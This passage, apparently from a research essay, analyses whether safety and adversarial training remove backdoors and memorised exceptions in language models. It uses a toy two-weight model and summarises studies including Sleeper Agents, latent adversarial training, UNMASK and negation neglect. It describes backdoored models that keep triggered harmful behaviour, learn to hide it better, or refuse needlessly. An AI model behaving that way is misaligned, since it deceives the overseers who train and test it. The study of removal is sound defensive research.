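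Suppose we extend the two-weight model so that a shared weight w supports poor answers on every prompt and each example also has its own weight. Training on an example with a poor answer pushes both weights up, so the log-loss does not lower w, though weight decay could. With j such examples, the weight-decay penalty for a given sum of w and an example's own weight is smallest when w supplies j/(j + 1) of that sum, which is two thirds for two examples and 99% for a hundred. This would explain why more examples weaken the effect. But the model needs long training to reach that balance, and in the experiments, weight decay did not improve the locked models' performance.

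Adding random noise to the weights or rescaling them did not help, so simple damage to the lock does not seem to be the cause either. The cause remains unclear. The effect appeared in models with 7 billion parameters, in GPT-2 models trained from scratch and in smaller toy models, but it was tiny in one 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

The claim that older behaviour returns everywhere else is too strong. In O'Neill's experiment, repeated training on single statements made the newest fact appear in answers to unrelated questions. In Orhan's experiment, one exposure to sequences of random words made ordinary sentences less probable. Password-locked models can lose a broad recent habit and return to a broad older ability. Repeated training on one newsletter doesn't start with such a habit and ability, so it could cause priming instead.

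### High and low learning rates

Experiments from 2026 tested whether training on prompts where a model already behaves correctly also removes an implanted behaviour that appears only on other prompts. In one case, the instructions told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. The researchers first made a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters mention elephants regardless of the flag. They then trained it on correct answers from another model, using only prompts with the flag set to 0 and leaving out the exceptional context, a flag of 1. Backdoors that survive safety training pose a similar problem, because that training data also lacks the trigger.

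The learning rate often decided whether further training removed the implanted behaviour. In several settings, a high rate removed it but a rate N times lower did not, even with 6N times as many steps. In some settings, 50N times as many were not enough. N ranged from 6 to 30. If removal depended only on the rate multiplied by the number of steps, N times as many steps would have been enough. The settings included answering in the wrong language and refusing to write in capitals.

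Accumulated noise could explain the smaller of these gaps. Under the 1/η² law, a rate ten times lower needs 100 times as many steps, which would explain why 60 times as many are too few. Noise cannot easily explain the larger gaps, because 500 times as many steps should be more than enough. Repeated runs of the same setting varied, and the researchers allowed for a factor of four, but that would cover only part of the excess at 500 times. A high rate may also move the network into a region of its parameters that small steps rarely reach.

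High learning rates often made the models worse at mathematics and following instructions. Brief training on a few good examples restored most of the lost performance in many cases and usually brought back little of the implanted behaviour. The high rate had apparently suppressed the models' mathematical and instruction-following abilities without erasing them. It may have done the same to the implanted behaviours. The experiments don't settle this, because they measured how often those behaviours appeared, not how quickly a model could relearn them.

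## Adversarial training that reaches the exception

When the search in adversarial training finds the context where the exception applies, it produces counterexamples that train the model directly against the exception, unlike further training that leaves out the newsletter. Their effect depends on how many there are, how heavily they are weighted in the loss, and whether the newsletter is still in the training data.

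### The search and the training step

The developer starts with a set of texts and a correct continuation for each, then repeats four steps.

1. Search among variants of each text for one where the model gives the correct continuation a low probability.
2. Pair that variant with the correct continuation.
3. Train the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities.
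4. Search again with the updated model, which may have new weaknesses.

In symbols, the aim is

min_θ Σᵢ max_{x′ ∈ S(xᵢ)} L(θ, x′, yᵢ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its correct continuation and L is the log-loss on yᵢ. The *search space* S(xᵢ) is the set of variants of xᵢ that the search may try. The inner maximum is the search for the worst variant, and the outer minimum is the training.

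After 20 exposures, the two-weight model's loss on "milk" is about 0.01 when the word follows ordinary text and 1.28 when it follows the newsletter's text. A thorough search would therefore select the newsletter's text if S(xᵢ) contains it.

For images, S(xᵢ) usually contains every picture whose pixel values differ from the original by no more than a set amount. Text has no such small changes, so researchers often let the search add a few tokens. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) added ten tokens to the end of the text in its main experiments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that gives about 10⁴⁷ variants, far too many to try them all.

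Their main search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with ten arbitrary tokens. It uses the gradient of the loss to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tests them, keeps the best one and repeats. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly found examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data. On several classification tasks, such as recognising spam, the share of successful attacks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved.

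The method assumes that every variant in the search space has the same correct answer. Adding ten stray tokens to a spam email leaves it spam, but adding a paragraph about decorating to the proverb may change the right ending. "Milk" is then correct only if the developer regards "paint" as a fault. If the developer wants the model to reproduce the newsletter accurately, the same procedure trains it to make a mistake.

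### Counterexamples in the two-weight model

Suppose the search finds the exceptional context and the developer adds *a* counterexamples that pair it with "milk". The quantity to minimise gains the term a·ln(1 + e^(c − s)), where s is again the shared weight and c the specific one. With p for the probability of "paint" in the exceptional context, the two conditions at the minimum are

λc = k(1 − p) − a·p and λ(s + c) = n/(1 + e^s).

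At a tie, p is one half and both weights equal (k − a)/(2λ), so

(k − a)(1 + e^((k − a)/2λ)) = n.

This is the earlier tie equation, with k − a in place of k. The tie therefore occurs when k − a = k*, where k* is the number of exposures needed for a tie without counterexamples. For n = 1,000 and λ = 1, k* is about 9.3. An exception with 20 exposures then ties with the pattern at about 10.7 counterexamples, so 11 are enough to restore the pattern.

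| Counterexamples a | Shared weight s | Specific weight c | Margin | Probability of "paint" | Best probability without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.58 | 5.54 | +0.96 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.63 | 5.03 | +0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 4.70 | +0.04 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 4.67 | 4.65 | −0.02 | 0.495 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 4.70 | 4.27 | −0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.84 | 3.03 | −1.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

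The last column is k/(k + a), because counterexamples turn the exceptional context into a shared one. Without weight decay, it takes 20 counterexamples to make the pattern as strong as an exception seen 20 times. With weight decay, it takes only about half as many, because the penalty on the specific weight already weakens the exception.

The eleventh counterexample changes the greedy output from "paint" to "milk", but random sampling would still produce "paint" almost half the time. After 100 counterexamples, the probability of "paint" is still 0.14. As long as the newsletter stays in the data, each exposure to it pushes the specific weight back up, so counterexamples can make the exception rare but cannot eliminate it.

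Giving each counterexample a weight of w in the loss moves the tie to k − wa = k*. With a weight of two, six counterexamples restore the pattern, and with a weight of eleven, one is enough. In practice, though, one heavily weighted counterexample may have less effect than several copies, as Souly and colleagues' results on crowded batches suggest.

The learning rate scales every update to the weights, including weight decay, so it does not change the point where the updates balance. Raising it therefore does not reduce the number of counterexamples needed, but the model reaches the balance sooner, which matters if adversarial training is short.

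If the original exceptions are no longer in the training data, k is zero and no example supports "paint". Without weight decay, the best probability is then 0/(0 + a), or zero, for any number of counterexamples. Even one would restore the pattern if training continued long enough, so the number mainly affects the speed. Starting from the first row of the table, with the earlier learning rate of 0.001, eleven counterexamples produce a tie in about 44 steps, compared with about 110 for decay and ordinary examples alone. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves both figures. About 91% of the specific weight remains at the tie, so training suppresses the exception long before erasing it.

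With more training, the specific weight settles at about −0.05. The ladder then makes "milk" very slightly more likely, because the counterexamples have taught the model a weak rule in the opposite direction.

### Searching inside the network

*Latent adversarial training* avoids the need to find the exact input by changing the network's activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns the text into activations, and the second part, g, turns those into an output. Their objective is

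min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

The search now covers every change δᵢ to the activations of size at most ε. Activations are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient directly, scaling δᵢ back whenever its size exceeds ε. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct answer despite the change. This method can put the network into the state that a trigger would cause without anyone having to find the trigger, but it may also train on states that no real text can produce.

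In the two-weight model, adversarial training barely weakens the exception if the limit ε is too small, because the search doesn't activate the exception enough. If the newsletter's context is a feature with an activation of 1 in the newsletter and 0 elsewhere, the search raises that activation to ε in an ordinary document. The margin there becomes εc − s, and training towards "milk" pushes c down with a force of ε times the probability of "paint". With the weights from the first row of the table, that force is 0.72 for ε = 1, the same as from a real counterexample, but only 0.07 for ε = 0.5 and less than 0.002 for ε = 0.1.

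Casper and colleagues tested the method on a text classifier that had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They planted eight errors in it, each a single mislabelled example repeated 250 times in the data. They call these errors trojans, another word for backdoors, but an error tied to a single text is closer to a memorised exception. They then trained the classifier on clean data while perturbing its third layer. For comparison, they ran adversarial training that perturbed the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the network's input.

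The comparison used the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary examples and accuracy on planted ones. For errors tied to single texts, latent training improved this area by 1.0% more than the embedding method did. For image classifiers with backdoors, the advantage was 68% when the trigger was a small patch, which is conspicuous and artificial, but 1.5% when it was a natural feature of the picture.

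Results for text generation were also mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each with 25 examples that paired a keyword with a nonsensical string. Latent training removed these backdoors more effectively than embedding training on one set of follow-up data and less effectively on another. Every method, including random perturbations, strengthened the backdoors at some settings.

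These searches looked for any change that raised the loss. A *targeted* search looks for changes that make the model produce a particular unwanted output, such as "paint", and training then teaches the model to produce the correct output despite the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied targeted search to five models with backdoors that caused harmful answers after a trigger. The training used a separate collection of harmful text, without the triggers or the models' own triggered answers, so it required only a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour.

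They trained each model for 1,024 steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, and compared this with DPO plus perturbations at four layers. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The table shows the four backdoors that have a full set of figures.

| Trigger | Before, trigger present | After DPO, trigger present | After DPO with latent search, trigger present | After DPO with latent search, no trigger |
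|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Perturbing the activations improved every triggered score by far more than DPO alone did. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all cases, but the last two columns suggest that some of each backdoor's effect remained. For one trigger, the gap is still almost four points. When they added approximate triggers that a human team reconstructed, that backdoor's score rose only from 0.00 to 0.69, and the others rose by about 0.5 to 1.1 points.

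Ordinary ability fell only slightly here, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, less than one percentage point lower than after DPO alone. The drop was larger when Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Compared with ordinary refusal training, adding perturbations to the embeddings and inner layers cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 3.9% to 0.9%, but lowered the MMLU score from 63.9% to 61.3%.

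Sheshadri and colleagues also tested relearning on models trained to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. Repeated training on two examples closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model after the usual forgetting methods, and 59.9% when those methods included latent search. Latent search made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it still came back easily. The researchers therefore say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the responsible mechanism. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and both groups found the method sensitive to the choice of layer.

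BEEAR, a related 2024 method that trains against perturbations of a model's internal representations, failed to remove the backdoors planted by two 2026 attacks on masked diffusion language models, according to the attacks' designers. These models begin with an answer made entirely of hidden tokens and fill it in over several steps, predicting many tokens at once. The designers report that the backdoors also survived clean fine-tuning and other defences built for ordinary language models.

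### Locating the trigger and retraining on it

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed backdoors of both these types by first identifying the trigger. Their method, UNMASK, hides each token of a prompt in turn and computes two scores. The first is the token's influence, measured by how much hiding it changes the predicted answer. The second is its independence from the rest of the prompt,

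m/(m + c),

where c is the probability of the token given the rest of the prompt, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is hidden. If the surrounding words lower a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, the score is 0.99. If they raise it to 0.1, the score is about 0.01. UNMASK multiplies the two scores, so a suspicious token is one that controls the answer but looks out of place.

When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, while the best of seven adapted rival methods detected 54.8%. UNMASK also picked out the right token in more than 99% of cases on average.

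Retraining then uses two copies of the backdoored model. The teacher copy stays fixed and sees a clean prompt, and the student copy sees the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Training minimises

D(teacher on x, student on x with trigger) + β·D(teacher on x, student on x),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second keeps its ordinary answers unchanged. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own predictions. Wang and colleagues set β to 1 and trained for 600 steps on 512 clean prompts, without needing a clean model or any correct answers written by people.

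Across 40 backdoored models, grouped into 12 settings, the mean rate of triggered behaviour fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The highest remaining rates, 0.04 and 0.05, were for backdoors that bypass refusals. Another language model rated the quality of ordinary answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rating barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. Ratings changed more in some settings, including a fall from 3.76 to 3.38 in one.

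UNMASK uses trigger-guided retraining, which is closely related to adversarial training. The first term of the loss supplies counterexamples by pairing the trigger with the answer that the model would give without it. But UNMASK needs a prompt that already contains the trigger. It identifies the trigger token and trains against it, and does not search for inputs that cause failures, either at the start or after each update. The numbers measure only how often the behaviour appears, so they don't show whether retraining erased it or only suppressed it.

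The two-weight model would predict near-complete removal here, because the planted examples are gone, so k is zero, and each of the 512 prompts provides a counterexample to the same narrow rule. The newsletter's exception would be harder to locate. A ladder fits naturally into a paragraph about decorating, so its independence score would be low, and hiding one word would leave the other cues in place. UNMASK did detect some less obvious triggers, including every prompt that began with one of three ordinary words, such as "please". For triggers of several tokens, it detected every triggered prompt in 12 of 16 settings. None of these tests used a cue that was spread across a whole passage and made sense in context.

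Training without the trigger weakened a backdoor much more slowly in a 2025 experiment. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How long the backdoor persisted depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the data, even though every version worked almost perfectly at first. They could not identify a simple rule from the three mixtures they compared.

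Another approach intervenes on internal features that different backdoors share. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations with a small number of active features. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on four other backdoors.

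Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a backdoor giving harmful advice for particular countries by 79%. Suppressing a different feature completely stopped a backdoor that caused needless refusals. But for a backdoor planted by directly editing the weights, suppressing the best feature reduced success by only 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that removing the shared features during training made new backdoors much less successful and didn't require access to the triggers.

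Such shared features might explain how latent search can weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger, because the perturbation can act on a mechanism that many triggers use. There is no obvious reason why a single word memorised from one newsletter would depend on the same mechanism. This would fit the weak result for Casper's mislabelled examples, although no experiment has tested the explanation.

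### Whether larger models gain more

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported clear benefits of model size. The researchers trained Pythia classifiers with 7 million to 1 billion parameters on attacked examples, adding 200 in each round. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds and appeared to level off at lower attack success rates. After ten rounds on film reviews against a weak version of GCG, a stronger version still succeeded about 50% of the time against the smaller models but less than 20% against the larger ones.

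The post also reported that training against random tokens protected models against GCG only if they were large enough. It suggested that larger models might learn a general defence, such as ignoring a suspicious ending.

A fuller study by Howe and colleagues at the same organisation, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, supports only some of this. It adversarially trained Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion. Larger models again needed fewer attacked examples. But each example takes more computation to find and train on in a larger model, so larger models needed more computation in total to reach the same robustness. With enough rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of all sizes, which suggests that the different plateaus in the earlier study came partly from stopping too soon. Larger models that started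 with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

The finding about random tokens did not hold up in the later study, where this training reduced GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helped the larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple defences are enough to make a very vulnerable model more robust, and that the larger models were already too robust to benefit as much.

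If people have to find the failures by hand, a model that learns from fewer examples has an advantage. If a program finds them, computation is the limiting factor, and the smaller model has the advantage because it needs less of it to reach the same robustness. In the spam task, doubling the computation of both attacker and defender favoured the attacker at any fixed model size, though less so in larger models.

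Neither study planted memorised exceptions. A larger model might need fewer counterexamples to restore "milk", but it would also have learned "paint" from fewer exposures to the newsletter. If greater size strengthens both kinds of update equally, it multiplies k and a by the same factor, so the best probability without weight decay, k/(k + a), stays the same. With decay, the tie is at k − a = k*, so multiplying both k and a means that restoring the pattern takes more counterexamples. If size doubled the effect of every example in the exceptional context and changed nothing else, 20 exposures would require 16 counterexamples instead of 11.

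Size did help when the attack moved only a short way from its position in training. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text, larger classifiers kept most of their protection against attacks that inserted them nine tenths of the way through. Smaller classifiers improved more slowly against these attacks or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

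## Adversarial training that misses the exception

A search can find failures but miss the exceptional context. Repeated training on the newsletter may have made "paint" more likely after any talk of decorating, as in the priming experiments. The search then finds other passages about decorating where the model wrongly writes "paint", and the developer trains on those without discovering the newsletter. These passages are *near misses*, texts that share some but not all of the exceptional context's cues. Training on near misses can narrow an exception to fewer contexts without removing it.

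### Two cues for one exception

Suppose two cues support "paint". The broad cue, any mention of decorating, adds 4 to its logit. The exact cue, the newsletter's account of the ladder and the green gloss, adds 4 more. The general pattern lowers the margin for "paint" by 3. A near miss contains only the broad cue, so its margin is 4 − 3 = +1. The newsletter contains both cues, so its margin is 4 + 4 − 3 = +5.

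Training that pairs near misses with "milk" lowers the weight of the broad cue. When that weight reaches 1, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2 after a near miss and 1 + 4 − 3 = +2 after the newsletter. The exact cue never appears in the training examples, so no gradient changes its weight.

| Stage | Broad cue | Exact cue | Near-miss margin | "Paint" after a near miss | Newsletter margin | "Paint" after the newsletter |
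|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | +1 | 0.73 | +5 | 0.99 |
| After training on near misses | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 | +2 | 0.88 |
| After training on closer near misses | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.27 |

The newsletter's margin stays 4 above that of a near miss however long this training lasts, because the difference is the weight of the exact cue. The developer would have to lower the margin of near misses to −4 to bring the newsletter to a tie. Each step lowers the margin in proportion to the probability of "paint", so the steps have less effect as that probability falls. Going from −2 to −4 takes about five times as many steps as going from +1 to −2.

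The gap between the two logits of "paint" is still 4, but the gap between the probabilities has grown from 0.26 to 0.76, so the model's output makes it look much better at distinguishing the newsletter from its imitations. A model can therefore seem more sensitive to an exceptional context when it has only stopped responding to other contexts.

If the newsletter is still in the training data, the model can get better at recognising it. Weakening the broad cue raises the model's loss on "paint" in the newsletter, so each exposure pushes the logit for "paint" up about 18 times as hard as before. Part of that push strengthens the exact cue.

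Closer near misses have the opposite effect. The last row of the table assumes that the search finds passages that activate the exact cue at half strength, perhaps because they mention a ladder but no gloss. Their margin starts at 4 + 2 − 3 = +3. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its cue's activation, so the exact cue's weight falls half as far as the broad cue's. By the time the margin reaches −2, the broad cue's weight is 0 and the exact cue's is 2, so the pattern wins in the newsletter too, although the search never found the newsletter.

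*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that near misses, meaning plausible but incorrect answers, are especially effective as negative examples and make models much better at telling them from right answers. The same sensitivity lets a model learn which inputs an exception covers instead of unlearning the exception.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave Claude models a backdoor and then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training on automatically generated prompts. None removed the backdoor. In the reinforcement-learning tests, larger models retained it more strongly. The researchers did not compare model sizes for supervised training.

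According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behaviour more effectively. The model in the two-cue example would show the same result if the search found prompts that set off the behaviour without the real trigger. We cannot tell from a change in output alone whether the models came to respond more strongly to the trigger or less strongly to other prompts.

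One objection is that deliberately implanted behaviour may be unusually durable, because researchers can keep adding examples until the behaviour is reliable. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger explains that researchers build such models to create an example of the problem they fear, apply the remedies they would expect to be sufficient in practice, and see how well those remedies work. The experiment is worth running because a remedy that fails on a known backdoor is not reliable in general, but the backdoor's survival rate is not an estimate for the newsletter case.

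Later attempts to reproduce the result also suggest that implanted behaviour is not always durable. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a certain tag was in the prompt. The replicators then trained these models on ordinary questions without the tag, paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

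Some of the models had learned from *distilled reasoning*, meaning answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad that was then deleted. The models also differed in the optimiser used to implant the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Training on normal answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
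| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Some of these results contradict the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it seemed to make them less durable. The smaller model was, if anything, more resistant to backdoor removal. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and training on normal answers removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. They don't claim that the original result was wrong, but they predict that training on pirate answers would have removed the original models' backdoors.

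"Removed" may be too strong a word for the last column. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several runs with normal answers, it disappeared early and came back later, for reasons they could not identify.

A follow-up by the same group covered 15 backdoors. In the more durable models, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. The group found no clear effect of model size, and distilled reasoning again made backdoors less durable.

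The replication and the follow-up show that a backdoor's durability depends on details of how researchers implant it. Neither used adversarial training, so they do not test the claim that training on imitations of the trigger makes a model better at recognising the real one.

### Narrowing without a planted trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found narrowed behaviour in models trained without a designed trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The safe recipes worked like near misses, because they had the same form as the harmful ones but called for a different answer.

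With 20% of the recipes poisoned, the model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of general questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned the sea or fish. It did so 4.3% of the time when a question about making money quickly specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a remark about being bored on a road trip was changed to a fishing trip. None of these questions asked for a recipe, so the behaviour had spread well beyond its training examples but was still tied to their subject.

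In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of computer code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the general questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for answers as a Python string.

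The order of training made a large difference. When the researchers trained on the insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, and the original GPT-4o's rate was zero. The two-cue example suggests that order matters because the bad examples in a mixture keep strengthening their own cues while the good ones weaken everything else, whereas in the later training no examples reinforce the bad behaviour.

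The objection about implanted behaviour applies only partly to these experiments, because the cue was a by-product of the data. But the researchers still chose the harmful examples and supplied hundreds or thousands of them, far more than one newsletter.

### Corrections that teach the forbidden text

Training may have to teach a model what a particular text is in order to make that text unlikely. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether the model could then use that knowledge to produce the text in another context.

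The texts were passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from an alphabet of 26. Roger trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, in three phases.

1. The model learned to produce random passwords after the word "regular". With nothing to memorise, the best it could do was to give each token a probability of 1/26.
2. Direct preference optimisation taught it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 forbidden ones after "regular". Each forbidden password appeared 60 times in training. Roger froze the second half of the network, so the model had to store the passwords in the first half, where later layers could use them in other contexts.
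3. The model learned to produce 95% of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while the training against all of them after "regular" continued.

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared after "reverse". They appeared only in examples that trained the model not to produce them. Roger measured the probability that the model assigned to these passwords after "reverse".

Over eight runs, this probability peaked at an average of 13% above chance, or about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, that makes guessing a complete password about seven times as likely, but the chance is still below one in 10²¹. The result shows that the corrections leaked information, but too little for anyone to recover a password using this model.

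Roger recorded the best result from any point in the third phase, which could make a chance fluctuation look like learning. As a control, he applied the same measure to random passwords, which never appeared more than once in training, and they stayed slightly below chance. The effect also disappeared when he left out the two prefixes or did not freeze half of the network. It appeared in only some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. Even then, the model produced the forbidden passwords slightly too often only for a time.

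The design needs the third phase because it rewards the model for turning forbidden passwords into permitted ones. Without that reward, a model might store the corrections and never use them. The risk also depends on the form of the correction. Preference training includes "paint" as the rejected answer, which identifies the exact word to avoid, whereas a counterexample trained with log-loss need not contain "paint".

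Experiments from 2026 found a much larger effect when the forbidden content was part of the text that the model learned to predict. The researchers wrote documents around six invented claims, such as that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. They added several sentences before and after each document to warn that its content was false, then fine-tuned a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. The share of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% for documents without the warnings. The researchers call this *negation neglect*. With the annotated documents in its prompt instead, the same model treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of answers.

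Negation neglect and Roger's result have different causes. Negation neglect occurs because log-loss rewards a model for predicting every word of a document, including the words of a claim that the next sentence denies. Training on a complaint that quotes the newsletter's odd use of "paint" could therefore strengthen the exception, while training on a plain counterexample would not. In Roger's second phase, by contrast, training lowered the probability of the forbidden text.

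The wording of the denial mattered a great deal. The share fell to 39.9% when the documents also gave the true version of events. When each sentence contained its own negation, as in "did not win", it was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The researchers also trained a model on annotated documents together with answers that rejected the claim, and it learned to reject the claim. When they continued training on the documents alone, it soon treated the claim as true again. The documents were synthetic and the training was fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker in pre-training, where other texts usually contradict a false claim.

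### Corrections memorised one by one

The two-cue example assumes that corrections lower the weight of the broad cue, but a model can instead learn a separate correction for the specific wording of each near miss. In the extreme case, each trained near miss gets its own weight of −3 and the broad cue stays at 4. The trained passages then have a margin of −2, while a new near miss still has +1 and the newsletter +5. The corrections are themselves memorised exceptions, and the developer sees perfect results on every failure the search found.

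Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, found signs of this in BERT. They trained it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using three adversarial methods that perturb the word embeddings. The loss on attacked training sentences fell to zero within a few passes through the data, while the loss on attacked test sentences kept rising. This is *robust overfitting*, in which a model becomes robust to attacks on its training examples but not on new ones.

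They then attacked the training sentences from new random starting points. Two of the three models still classified almost all of them correctly, so the protection extended beyond the exact perturbations used in training. But when the researchers strengthened the attack with more than the ten search steps used in training, accuracy fell sharply even on the training sentences.

Weight decay did not solve the problem at any of the seven strengths tested. In the two-weight model, decay favours a shared weight over many separate ones, so it should have encouraged a general correction. *Flooding* worked better. It replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is a chosen level. When L falls below b, training reverses direction, which stops the model from fitting every example perfectly. However, loss can rise partly because a model becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong, so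 the rise may overstate how many new sentences the models failed on.

The other main results come from image classifiers. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) assigned completely random labels to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One adversarial method still reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training pictures. The labels followed no general rule, so the network had memorised a correction for each picture and the region around it. A second method failed to learn the random labels at all, although the two methods perform similarly on true labels. So even when a network has the capacity to memorise corrections, a given training procedure may not make it do so.

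Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to labels that assign all the probability to one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can make them truly ambiguous. If training still requires complete confidence in one class, the network can reach it only by memorising the image. Penalising overconfident predictions removed much of the overfitting.

The same could happen with a near miss. In some passages about decorating, "paint" is a reasonable word, and training the model to always predict "milk" pushes it to be more certain than the text justifies. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a related finding in image classifiers, where memorising unusual examples hardly improved robustness and reduced it when those examples resembled another class.

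BERT's task had two possible answers and the image task had ten, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. None of these studies planted an exception and then trained on near misses to it. They make it plausible that a model trained adversarially on text will memorise the corrections, but they do not show how often this happens.

### Telling a narrowed exception from a removed one

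Testing on more near misses of the same kind cannot show that an exception has only narrowed. In the two-cue example, the near misses have a margin of −2 whether the exact cue has a weight of 4 or 0. Only a text that contains the exact cue separates the two cases, because its margin is +2 if the weight is 4 and −2 if the weight is 0. A developer who knows the exceptional context should therefore keep it, or some of its cues, out of the adversarial training and use them for testing.

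A developer who doesn't know the context has to guess which cues might matter. Dubiński and colleagues did this by adding features of the training data to standard questions. The cues that worked were not always obvious. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious, a method meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. The model then gave bad answers under harmless system prompts, including one with an instruction to seek the truth. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model.

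Rare failures also take many samples to detect. At a rate of 0.41%, a hundred answers have about a one in three chance of including a bad one, and it takes about 730 to raise that chance to 95%. For a single contested word, measuring the margin avoids the need for so many samples.

The model itself may supply the missing context. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that implanted their behaviour, so those examples can be extracted from the model. This approach might work even better on an exception tied to one document, since the model can apply the exception only by recognising that document's text. But a model may recognise a passage it cannot reproduce, so a failed extraction does not prove that the exception is gone.

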